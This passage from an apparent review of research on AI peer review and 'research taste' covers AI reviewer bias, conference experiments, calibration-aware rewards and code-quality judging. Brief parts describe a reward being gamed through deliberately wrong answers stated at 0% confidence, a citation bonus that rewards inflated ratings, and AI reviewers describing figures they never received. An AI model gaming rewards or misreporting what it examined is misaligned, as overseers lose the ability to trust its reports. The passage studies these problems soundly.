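The same problem affects a comparison in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which used reviews that ICLR 2026 had received. An AI-text detector classified 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score predicted the final decision with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average AI score. Because most reviews were human, the human average usually combined more reviews, which would make it more reliable even if a single human reviewer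 were no better than a single AI reviewer.

An AI reviewer's scores depend on its instructions as well as its model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that the template a model fills in strongly influences how closely its scores match human ones. It also tested AgentReview, a system in which several AI agents act as the reviewers, and found that it gave accepted and rejected papers nearly the same scores.

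Some studies record the confidence a model states with its rating. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that most models stated more confidence than human reviewers of the same papers, typically by 0.3 to 0.8 points on the conference's scale. A harsh model can still be more confident than people are. But a confidence of "4" doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models are calibrated. Jev does give probabilities, but Leysen and colleagues had no outcomes to compare them with because ICLR had not yet made its decisions.

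### What a statement about AI use can change

ICLR now requires authors to state how they used AI, and Leysen and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether this statement affects ratings. They changed only the statement and compared each version with one saying that the authors had used no AI.

Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research did not significantly change average ratings. The changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points.

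Another version stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step. That statement lowered ratings significantly for three of the six reviewers. When the models gave only ratings, Argon's fell by 0.48 points and Sonnet's by 0.19, while Jev's most likely rating fell by 0.11. A statement that AI had done everything lowered every reviewer's ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

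To see how many decisions such a penalty could change, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that one AI reviewer rates highest. They added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time, while every other paper still reported no AI use. Some accepted papers would lose their place after a second review even without the statement, so the researchers subtracted that share. Because of the agent statement, a further 13% of accepted papers lost their place with Jev, 16% with Argon and 18% with Sonnet.

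With Jev, the result also depends on how the conference turns probabilities into a rating. It could take the most likely rating, as above, or average the six possible ratings, weighted by probability. The agent statement lowered this average by 0.44 points, and in the simulation an extra 77% of accepted papers lost their place, although the reviews were the same.

The average is so sensitive because it can take many values and many accepted papers are just above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 8.50 and four accepted papers have averages of 8.55, 8.70, 8.80 and 9.40. Subtracting 0.44 from each puts three below the cutoff. Yet each paper's most likely rating could stay the same if the statement only made a 10 somewhat less likely and an 8 somewhat more likely.

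Leysen and colleagues consider the penalty a bias, since the reviewers checked nothing and the papers were otherwise identical. But if experiments run by agents contain more hidden errors, a reviewer who estimates the chance that a result is true should arguably lower the estimate. How much to lower it is a question of calibration, which the experiment couldn't answer because it didn't establish whether the results were true. The penalty gives authors a reason to understate their use of AI, whether or not the doubt is justified. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but hide it from the AI reviewer.

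The experiment used one wording for each kind of AI use, so part of the effect may come from the wording. Also, only one paper in the simulation discloses agent use. If every paper disclosed it and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change.

### Famous universities and AI-written papers

An author's university can also influence a rating. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten recent papers from a leading journal, with invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious universities nearby. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The study used a model from 2024, and its more than 400,000 responses made very small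 effects detectable.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of author prestige on the review scores of two models. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.43 with no authors listed, 7.44 with authors from top universities and 7.38 with authors from obscure ones. Pixtral-Large showed the same pattern.

This is less reassuring than it seems. Both are older open models, and their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including one that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. If their scores barely change with quality, they may not change much with anything else. The obscure universities were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned a bias against them. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models that did find a consistent bias towards highly ranked institutions.

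Hiding the authors' names may not be a sufficient remedy. GPT-4o-mini could identify who actually wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model. At ICLR, reviews written with AI help scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when the researchers took paper quality into account.

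Reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, and a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak. These reviews could therefore raise the scores of AI-assisted papers more on average without favouring them. Suppose they add one point to each weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 60% of AI-assisted papers and 25% of the others are weak, the average increase is 0.60 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 for the others.

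That finding concerns human reviewers who had help from AI. A model working alone could behave differently. Leysen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI reviewers rated AI-written papers above human-written ones. Sharma and colleagues found that the ratings in reviews written entirely by a model fell in such a narrow range that they didn't separate good papers from bad ones, while human reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the model.

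### Are the criticisms right?

An AI reviewer whose ratings are far too high could still find real faults. The 45 scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, which the previous section used to assess human reviewers, also rated criticisms from three leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code, and search the web. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper.

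The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. They rated the correct ones for significance, from 0 to 2, and then judged whether those with at least some significance had enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, had the top rating for significance and had enough evidence:

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | All three |
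|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models lead the top-rated human, but only GPT-5.2's lead is statistically significant. All three were wrong more often than that human and made up for it mainly by raising more significant points.

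The scientists also agreed least about significance. When two of them rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60% of the time. So deciding whether a criticism matters may take taste even when people can check whether it is true.

The limit of five criticisms could have helped the models, because human reviewers often listed minor points too. Kim and colleagues see the limit as a stricter test for the models, and one of their later results is some evidence that it made little difference. In their benchmark, where an AI judge replaces the scientists, raising the limit from five to fifteen did not lower the share of GPT-5.4's criticisms that passed (94% before and 95% after). But the judge also passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists passed 60%, so the judge appears to be much too lenient.

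Newer models weren't clearly better on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the good points that human reviewers had made, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 raised 27%, compared with 32% for GPT-5.2.

The scientists also wrote comments on the AI reviews, from which Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses. Five of them account for almost three quarters of the 260 negative comments:

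- ignorance of a field's norms (54 comments), as when GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that teams at CERN normally keep internal;
- demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46);
- claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37), as when Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air-quality study had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper gave an equation for doing so;
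- repetition of what the other AI reviewers had already raised (28);
- vague or wordy reviews with no clear recommendation (24).

The two most common complaints are about how much weight a reviewer gives to a problem, and the problem itself is often real. Wine judges show a similar gap between noticing and grading. A reviewer can raise mostly important points and still exaggerate some of the others, so these complaints are compatible with the models' high scores for significance.

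The models did best at laborious checks. Of 132 positive comments, 45 praised their scrutiny of statistics and methods, and 28 praised their reading of the submitted code. GPT-5.2 compared an equation in one paper with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two methods the paper used. The scientist who assessed this criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

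### Why a second AI reviewer adds less

Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted two criticisms as a match if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs matched when both reviews came from AI models, and about 3% when both came from people.

These percentages seem low because most pairs compare unrelated criticisms. Human reviews averaged about nine criticisms, so each criticism in one review had about 9 × 0.03, or 0.3, matches in the other. AI reviews averaged only about four, but each criticism had about 4 × 0.21, or 0.8, matches, so a second AI reviewer mostly repeats the first.

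This repetition limits how much a panel of AI reviewers can find. On average, one model raised 27% of the points in a human review, and three models together raised 46%. If the three had found points independently, they would have raised 61% (1 − 0.73³). Some of the shortfall would occur with human reviewers too, because some faults are easier to spot than others.

Repetition also makes agreement weaker evidence. Three models may all report that a control experiment is missing because they overlooked the same page, and their agreement could make an editor wrongly sure of it.

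Scores have the same problem. Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR 2026 papers, and found that the AI scores correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If those figures hold for any number of AI reviewers, the average of $k$ of them will have a correlation with the human scores of

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + 0.49(k-1)}}$$

The average score of three AI reviewers has a correlation of 0.18 with human scores, and adding more reviewers can't raise it above 0.21. Yet by the Spearman-Brown formula, that average has a reliability of 0.74, so the panel would look trustworthy to anyone who measured only how well its members agree. The correlation of 0.15 between a single model and human reviewers is uncertain because it comes from only 60 papers, and human scores are themselves noisy. But the models correlate much more strongly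 with each other, at 0.49, which suggests that they share preferences that human reviewers don't.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the models reuse questions across very different papers. One phrase, used to ask how the method handles something, appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. No phrase in the human reviews was nearly as common.

Adding a single AI reviewer to a human panel avoids most of this repetition. In Kim and colleagues' study, only about 5% of pairs matched when one review came from a human and the other from a model. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer made. Of these, 82% were correct, though the scientists found them less significant on average than the criticisms that humans had also made.

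### AI reviews at real conferences

AAAI tried this arrangement in autumn 2025 for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewers.

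The organisers then surveyed authors and reviewers and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. But they thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would struggle to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

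People chose whether to respond to the survey and knew which reviews came from AI, so the survey measures opinion better than accuracy. To test accuracy, Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. A model with a single prompt found 43% of them, and the full system, which examines a paper in several stages and can run code and search the web, found 64%. The full system found 76% of errors in technical correctness but only 45% of errors about the significance of the work. The stage that examined significance had found 53%, so the system left some of those errors out of its final review. The test favours long reviews because it did not count false alarms.

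The older models in Alharbi's study found 12% of 145 planted errors, and 22% when instructed to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received. People can miss planted errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw.

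Their own study was a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. It tested rules for human reviewers rather than AI reviewers. One rule banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors would accept either rule, the organisers randomly assigned 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser rule. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the looser rule. Average scores and confidence were nearly identical, and reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer.

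The result suggests that allowing reviewers limited help from AI does little to change their verdicts. It is weaker evidence about the effect of using AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way it prohibited.

A second part of the experiment compared reviews of the same 940 papers by reviewers under different rules. Their average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.07. An AI-text detector classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35% under the looser rule. Because this gap is only 13 percentage points, AI-written text could have shifted each affected review's score by half a point and the average difference would still have been within the margin of error (0.13 × 0.5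 is about 0.07).

NeurIPS has designed an experiment in which reviewers work more closely with a language model, some with minimal guidance and others with structured guidance. The senior researchers who oversee the reviews will rate them without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had.

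## Can a model learn research taste from the record of what succeeded?

Most of the AI reviewers in the previous section were general-purpose models that nobody had trained to judge papers. Developers can try to improve on them by training a model on the record of which papers succeeded. The record is large and easy to collect, and a model can get feedback on more papers in a day than an editor does in a career. But the model learns to predict the measures of success in that record, such as citations or journal prestige, which are only proxies for quality.

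### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of papers from the same subfield and about the same date, drawn from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. In each pair, the paper with more citations counts as the better one. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, which left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

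They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each pair:

1. The model reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, and has to say which paper has more citations.
2. It writes eight answers, each with some reasoning followed by "A" or "B".
3. An answer earns 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't.
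4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The model saw each pair of papers twice, in a different order each time, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. An open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 69.7% before training and 82.7% after. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%. With 1,000 test pairs, the trained model's lead of 1.1 points could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers (87.5% against 83.5%). Still, training brought a fairly small open model level with a leading one. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than those used in training, the trained model scored 83.1%.

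These tests are easier than many real choices. For the main test, Tong and colleagues used only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. Editors often have to choose between papers whose counts will end up much closer, and the judge would presumably be right less often about those.

Some of what the judge learned carries over to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the same model only on computer science, its score rose from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics.

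### Learning from journal tiers

Gong and colleagues used journal prestige instead of citations. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, authors and journal.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on roughly 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field, using a simpler method than reinforcement learning. The model reads a pitch and assigns a probability to each of the four tiers, and training raises the probability of the correct tier. The model writes no reasoning, and the probability of the tier it picks serves as its confidence.

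In management, the best fine-tuned model put 59.2% of pitches in the right tier, where random guessing would get 25%. The 48 editors and board members from the section on human experts got 41.6% by majority vote, and 11 leading models from early 2026 averaged 31.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because they rated how good each idea was, on a scale that matched the tiers, while the fine-tuned models were trained on 4,479 examples of where ideas were published. But the experts' confidence didn't predict which of their answers were right.

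The leading models seem to have struggled mainly with where to draw the lines between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used "limited". When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, three of the leading models were right 74% to 79% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, so it beat the leading models by about 8 points on pairs, compared with 24 on tiers. Fine-tuning somewhat improved its ranking of ideas, but much of what it learned was probably how strict each tier is.

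The fine-tuned models' confidence was much better than that of GPT-5.5, which had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.626 across the eight fields. GPT-5.5 was right 32% of the time, so an error that large means its average confidence was about 95%. The fine-tuned models varied a lot:

| Field | Accuracy of the most accurate model | ECE of that model | Lowest ECE of the three models |
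|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Economics | 69.5% | 0.178 | 0.084 |
| Communication | 67.5% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Management | 59.2% | 0.358 | 0.096 |
| Political science | 58.5% | 0.147 | 0.078 |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 0.141 | 0.092 |

In management, the most accurate model had the worst calibration of any fine-tuned model in any field. Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 57.5% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.096. It would be the better choice for an editor who wants to use the model's confidence.

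Gong and colleagues also tested selective prediction. On the tenth of pitches where a model was most confident, accuracy averaged 94.6%, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. That tenth is only 20 pitches per field, or 12 in management, and a model that gets all 20 right could still have a true accuracy as low as 86%. The evidence is stronger in psychology, where GPT-4.1-nano made no errors on the 60 pitches it was most confident about.

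All these figures come from test sets with equal numbers of pitches in each tier. As with the AI scores for paintings, a journal would need to correct the model's confidence for how common each tier is among its own submissions. If only 5% of submissions belonged in the top tier, an 80% confidence that a pitch was top-tier, accurate on the test, would fall to about 39%.

### Should the model reason first?

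Reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked well for Tong and colleagues, but it did worse than direct fine-tuning for Gong and colleagues. Their management model trained this way scored 40.3%, while the fine-tuned ones scored 55% to 59%. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, found a similar gap on another task, predicting which of two methods works better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the answers alone raised its accuracy from 51% to 77%. When they fine-tuned it on samples of its own reasoning that had led to right answers, its accuracy was 48%.

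These results don't contradict each other, because Tong and colleagues never compared reinforcement learning with direct fine-tuning. Direct fine-tuning might have done even better on their pairs.

Gong and colleagues suggest that judgments of this kind are tacit, so putting them into words makes them worse. Their evidence is that GPT-5.5 did no better with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%). Wen and colleagues instead suspect that training taught GPT-4.1 bad reasoning, because the model began close to chance and many of its right answers were lucky guesses with bad reasoning attached.

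With enough training data, a model may improve a lot even if it starts out badly. Tong and colleagues' smallest model scored 5.3% before training, mainly because its answer tended to depend on which paper came first, and 61.9% after. But they had about 160 times as many training examples as Gong and colleagues had in management.

The reward design may also have held back Gong and colleagues' model, which received 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. If the model assigns equal probability to all four tiers, choosing either middle tier gives an average reward of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.40, while choosing the top or bottom tier gives 0.325. The reward therefore favours middle tiers when the model is uncertain, although the test gave no credit for near misses. The experiment is reasonable evidence that direct fine-tuning is the better choice when examples are few, but weak evidence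 that taste can't be put into words.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Tong and colleagues' judge picks the paper it predicts will be cited more, but doesn't output a confidence level. Suppose it also had to output one, and the reward still depended only on whether the pick was right. If the judge assigns paper A a 60% chance of being the more cited one, the expected reward for answering "A" is 0.6, whether it reports 60% or 99% confidence. The reward therefore gives no incentive to report the actual estimate.

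Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by subtracting the Brier score as a penalty, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2$$

This is largest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. In the example, the judge would score 0.36 for "A, 60% sure", about 0.21 for "A, 99% sure" and 0.16 for "B, 40% sure". It scores highest by naming the more likely paper and stating its confidence honestly.

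Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model answering an open question could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even when right answers earn 1. On average, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward avoids this problem, and that other proper scores also work if their penalties have an upper limit.

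Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a logarithmic penalty based on the probability given to the right tier, so a model couldn't gain by choosing a wrong answer. That penalty is a proper score, which may explain why most of their models were fairly well calibrated without any extra term. A model can still become overconfident by memorising a small training set, which might have happened to the one with an ECE of 0.358.

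Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, its accuracy was 63.0% and its ECE was 0.37. With the Brier term, its accuracy was 62.1% and its ECE was 0.03. On math problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

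The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. Across six other datasets, the model trained on the paragraph questions had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary reward. Confidence that is off by 21 percentage points on average is still poor. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained with only a Brier reward had an ECE of 0.16 on the trivia questions it was trained for and 0.33 on school mathematics.

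Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict when the ordinary one was right, and got an ECE of 0.07 on the original questions and 0.24 on the others. This is nearly as good as the Brier reward but requires running two large models. *PaperScorer* (2026), which predicts whether a paper will be accepted, uses temperature scaling, which takes less compute. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, making all its probabilities more or less extreme without changing the ranking. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead builds on the combined reward by also using the confidence a model states in its reasoning.

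All of these experiments except *PaperScorer* used questions with known answers. A developer could use the same reward to train a judge of papers, but the judge's confidence would apply to the proxy, such as citations.

Rewards designed for taste can also encourage exaggeration. *ReviewGuard*, the AI reviewer trained on later citations, converts a paper's citations into a target from 0 to 10, with 50 or more citations counting as 10. The reviewer loses 1.8 points of reward for each point by which its rating misses the target. It also gets a bonus of 4 for rating a paper at least 7 if the paper later gets more than 150 citations. Suppose a paper will get either 25 citations, for a target of 5, or more than 150. Without the bonus, a rating of 7 has a higher expected reward than a rating of 5 only if the chance of more than 150 citations is above 50%. The bonus lowers that threshold to about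 32%. This may help the reviewer find highly cited papers, but it means that a 7 no longer reflects the reviewer's true estimate of the target.

### What citations and prestige leave out

A judge can predict citations from things that have little to do with merit, such as a famous author or a fashionable topic. To test both explanations, Tong and colleagues tried their judge on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so fame and topic can't account for the whole gain.

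Fashion is harder to rule out. Training on citations also raised the judge's accuracy at predicting which of two papers would get more attention online, from 78% to 86%. The attention score counts things like news stories and social media posts, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure scientific quality. The judge may have partly learned what attracts attention, although good papers may attract it too. The citation counts for the 2025 papers also date from July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old, which is too early to separate lasting work from a passing fashion.

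Gong and colleagues criticise citations as a training signal because citations depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections, and reviewers can't see them when deciding on a paper. Journal tier, by contrast, records the publication decision itself. But if "good" means that a leading journal published the paper, a model can't learn that the journal was wrong. Medical journals have rejected papers that later became highly cited, and a model that matched their decisions perfectly would reject the same papers. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

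A paper's tier also depends on how well the authors carried out and wrote up the project, which the model can't see from a pitch. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore score below 100%.

The models may also have learned to recognise what kind of article each journal publishes. Some of the psychology journals specialise in review articles, for example, so a model could gain accuracy by noticing that a pitch describes a review. A model can notice such a cue without knowing which tier it goes with, until fine-tuning teaches it. It is therefore unconvincing when Gong and colleagues argue that, if such surface cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would have done better than chance.

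Their other tests give mixed evidence. When they cut the management pitches to two or three sentences, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model apparently relied on details that had little to do with the central idea. The management-trained GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, so some of what it learned was general, but most was specific to management. Testing the models on journals absent from training would better show whether they recognise good ideas or familiar journals.

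Standards also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 test, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles also used the label "exceptional" about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals becoming more selective. A well-calibrated judge would therefore need regular retraining to stay calibrated.

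### Predicting which method will win

Other training targets have firmer answers. Wen and colleagues asked which of two AI methods would do better on a set of at least three benchmarks, a question whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For example, two methods might both be ways to get a model to ignore its safety training, and the better one succeeds more often.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers took both methods in each pair from the same paper. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and connected it to a program that searches earlier papers for relevant findings. On 1,585 newer pairs, the system picked the better method 77% of the time. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with the same search program.

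Wen and colleagues also had 25 experts in language processing judge 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on questions like these could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%, but the experts' result is a reason to be wary of their intuition about what will work.

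The system's accuracy was about the same when the older method won, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to pick the newer one, even though papers usually report new methods that beat old ones. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method didn't mislead it either. Wen and colleagues then used a language model to suggest other features the system might rely on, such as how complex a method is, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81.3% when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. The system seems to have some general preferences, but it can often pick the winner even when they don't favor it.

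A harder test used 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for an earlier study. The system had to predict whether each idea would beat an existing method, and it was right about 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The lower accuracy may be closer to what a laboratory could expect, because published papers leave out many of the ideas that failed.

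Winning on benchmarks is a narrow kind of success, since a method can beat its rival by a small margin and still not matter. But a Brier reward would be more useful for predicting benchmark wins than for predicting citations, because an experiment can settle which method wins.

### From judging to proposing

Tong and colleagues count the ability to propose good ideas as part of scientific taste, and they used their judge to train a model that proposes them. But a model that can pick the better of two ideas can't necessarily come up with a good one.

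In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely AI models' proposals resemble the research people go on to do. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

Citation matching measures whether proposals draw on the same earlier work as the papers. If a proposal cites 30 works, a paper cites 40, and they share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 60 distinct works, or 17%. Each proposal is scored against its closest paper, and each paper against its closest proposal. Idea matching uses a language model to check whether a proposal and a paper share the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and gives more weight to rare matches.

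Human papers don't match each other very closely either. When compared with one another, the 2026 papers scored 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas. The AI proposals scored about 26% as high as the human papers on citations and 18% as high on ideas, so a typical AI proposal's idea score was about 2%.

The human authors had an advantage because someone writing in the summer of 2026 could respond to papers from that spring, while the agents had only the older literature. The human authors also vastly outnumbered the agents, but this explains less of the gap in scores than one might expect. When Zhong and colleagues made some groups of proposals up to 17 times larger, the scores rose slowly and then levelled off far below the human level.

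The agents found the right problems more often than the right approaches. In one case, a human paper and an AI proposal both addressed the delay when a large model has to fetch parts of itself from slower memory. The paper's method trained the model to reuse the parts it had just used. The agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and trying to predict which parts it would need next.

A research community can follow fashions and neglect good ideas, so an agent with better taste than the community would match it less. Zhong and colleagues therefore had eleven experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without telling them which were which. The papers averaged 49 out of 100 and the proposals 39. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, particularly on likelihood of success (47, compared with 54 for matched proposals and about 71 for the papers). Zhong and colleagues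 conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas, rather than good ideas the community had neglected.

That conclusion is probably right about the average proposal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals were almost the same (39 and 38). Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, so any prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the scores. Published ideas have usually already worked, while nobody had tried the proposals. That difference could explain much of the gap in expected success.

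Comparing the six models supports the objection. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas, so a score for resembling the community would have ranked it first. But it got the lowest ratings, averaging 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest human ideas and got the highest ratings, averaging 47, close to the human papers.

Averages are also a poor measure of the best proposals, and a researcher may need only one good idea. One reviewer gave 75 to a proposal that matched no human paper, and thought a human had written it. Someone would still have to find that proposal among hundreds of weaker ones. A judge trained on citations or journal tiers could help, but it might miss ideas that the community had overlooked.

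## Can the quality of code be judged beyond whether it works?

Two pieces of code can print exactly the same thing and still differ in quality. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a benchmark for coding agents, which are AI models that make changes to a software project on their own. The agent had to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it wherever the project prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, wanted the whole message to pass through the helper:

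```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper, and the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The helper currently writes to `std::cerr`, so both versions produce the same output, and a test that checks only that output can't distinguish them. But if somebody later changed the helper to write to a file, the maintainer's version would put the whole warning in the file, while Claude's would split it between the file and the screen.

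Tests can largely determine whether code behaves as required, but a reviewer still has to judge its readability, its design and how much of the project it changes.

### What maintainers reject

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 of how often maintainers would accept code that passes its tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. Its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

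Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged (accepted into the main code). METR didn't tell them where any change came from.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, rejecting about one in three that their own project had accepted. This resembles a test with blind duplicates, but a colleague may have made the original decision, and standards may have risen since. The 68% therefore combines disagreement between maintainers with any inconsistency in one person's judgment. Most of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

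METR adjusted the models' results by dividing each model's merge rate by the 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. This narrowed the gap between merge rates and automated test scores from 35 percentage points to about 24. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

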